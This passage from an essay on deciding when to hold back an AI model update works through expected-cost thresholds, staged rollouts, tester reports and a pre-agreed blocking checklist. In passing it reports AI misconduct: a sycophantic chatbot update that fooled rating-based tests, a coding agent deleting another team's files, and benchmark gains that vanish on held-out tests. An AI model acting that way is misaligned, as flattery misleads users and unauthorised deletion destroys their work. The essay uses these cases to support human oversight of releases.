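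Lambert quotes Jeff Bezos, the founder of Amazon, as saying that when data and anecdotes disagree, "the anecdotes are usually right". But a warning can justify delaying a release even if most such warnings are wrong.

### How likely does harm have to be?

Let p be the probability that a release is harmful, L the loss if the company releases a harmful system, and C the cost of needlessly holding back a good one. Releasing has an expected cost of pL, and holding back has an expected cost of (1 − p)C. The company should hold the release when pL is larger, which means when:

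p > C / (C + L)

If L is 20 and C is 1, the threshold is 1/21, or 4.8%.

Suppose 2% of updates are harmful, and expert testers express unease about 40% of the harmful ones and 10% of the good ones. Their unease has a likelihood ratio of 4, so it raises the probability that an update is harmful from 2% to about 7.5%. The update is still probably fine, but the company should hold it.

In 1,000 updates, the testers would object to 8 of the 20 harmful ones and 98 of the 980 good ones. Acting on every objection would avoid a loss of 8 × 20 = 160 and forgo a gain of 98. The company would be better off even though it would hold back about 12 good updates for each harmful one.

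Nobody knows L and C exactly, but a rough comparison is often enough. At a probability of 7.5%, holding is right if the loss from a harmful release is more than about 12 times the loss from a needless hold. The company should include harm to its users in this comparison. If it counted only its own share of the loss, say 3 of the 20, its threshold would rise to 25% and it would launch.

The company can also delay a release instead of canceling it. If a week's delay means a loss of 0.2 and allows time for a reliable test for the suspected problem, the threshold falls to about 1%. Since 2% of all updates are harmful, the company should run such a test on every update, whether or not anyone objects.

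### Releasing to a few users first

A company can also release an update to a small share of its users and withdraw it if something goes wrong. Let d be the probability that this stage reveals the harm, and s the share of the full loss that occurs before the company withdraws the update. The expected loss from a harmful update is then:

L × (1 − d + ds)

If the stage has a 90% chance of revealing the harm, and 5% of the loss occurs before it does, the expected loss falls from 20 to 2.9. The threshold rises to 1/(1 + 2.9), or about 26%, so a 7.5% chance of harm no longer justifies holding the update back from everyone.

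A small release helps only if the company looks for signs of the harm itself. OpenAI's A/B test was a small release too, but it relied on ratings and usage, which sycophancy can improve. For a harm like that, d is close to zero and the threshold stays near 4.8%. The full release revealed the problem within days because users described it in their own words. During a small release, the company should therefore collect written complaints and have people read some of the conversations. The release also has to last long enough for the harm to show. When Bing deliberately worsened its search results, the drop in visits took almost two weeks to become clear.

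A company can withdraw a model, but it can't always undo the damage. The files the coding agent deleted may have no backup. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the New York Times found nearly 50 cases of people having mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, including nine who were hospitalized and three who died. The April update was live for only a few days and can't account for all of these cases, but the cases show how serious the harm from a chatbot can be. A rollback also helps only if the earlier version is safe, and the version OpenAI restored was sycophantic too.

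### When every release draws complaints

If testers complain about every update, good or bad, a complaint by itself leaves the probability of harm at 2%. The company needs to look at what the testers complain about and how many of them raise the same problem.

Suppose ten testers try each update. Each has a 30% chance of reporting a particular problem if the update is harmful, and a 10% chance if it's good.

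| Result | Chance if harmful | Chance if good | Probability of harm afterward |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least one tester reports the problem | 97% | 65% | 3% |
| At least three testers report it | 62% | 7% | 15% |

With a threshold of 4.8%, the company should release the update if all it knows is that someone complained, and hold it if at least three testers reported the same problem. This calculation assumes that the testers judge the model independently. If they discuss it in a shared chat channel first, three complaints may be little more evidence than one, so the company should collect written reports before the testers talk to each other.

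A single report can be stronger evidence than several others combined. For example, one tester's log of the agent deleting another team's files should count for more than complaints from three testers who dislike its tone.

### A checklist to settle before testing

A company should decide what would block a release before it sees the results, because afterward it will find it easy to explain away an inconvenient warning. It should also give particular people the job of objecting. Dyck and colleagues found that auditors' share of fraud detections rose from 6% to 24% after the scandals at Enron and WorldCom, when a new standard gave auditors more responsibility for finding fraud. The scandals probably made auditors more careful too, so the standard may not explain the whole increase.

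For an update to the coding agent, the company could agree on these rules before anyone sees the scores:

| Question | Rule |
|---|---|
| Who may block the release? | The head of testing or the manager of the shared disk, neither of whom reports to the person leading the release |
| Which measurements block it? | Any deletion of another team's files, or a gain that mostly disappears on held-out tests |
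| Which human reports block it? | The same problem from three of the ten testers, or one report with a log that shows serious damage |
| Who must answer the objection? | The person leading the release, in writing and with new evidence about the problem; a higher pass rate doesn't count |
| What if nobody answers within a week? | The hold continues |
| Who settles a disagreement? | A named executive outside the product team, who must write down the reason |
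| How does the release begin? | With 5% of users, while reviewers read logs and complaints and keep a checked earlier version ready |
| What does the company record? | Every objection, including those it overruled, and whether the problem turned out to be real, so that it can estimate how informative its testers' warnings are |
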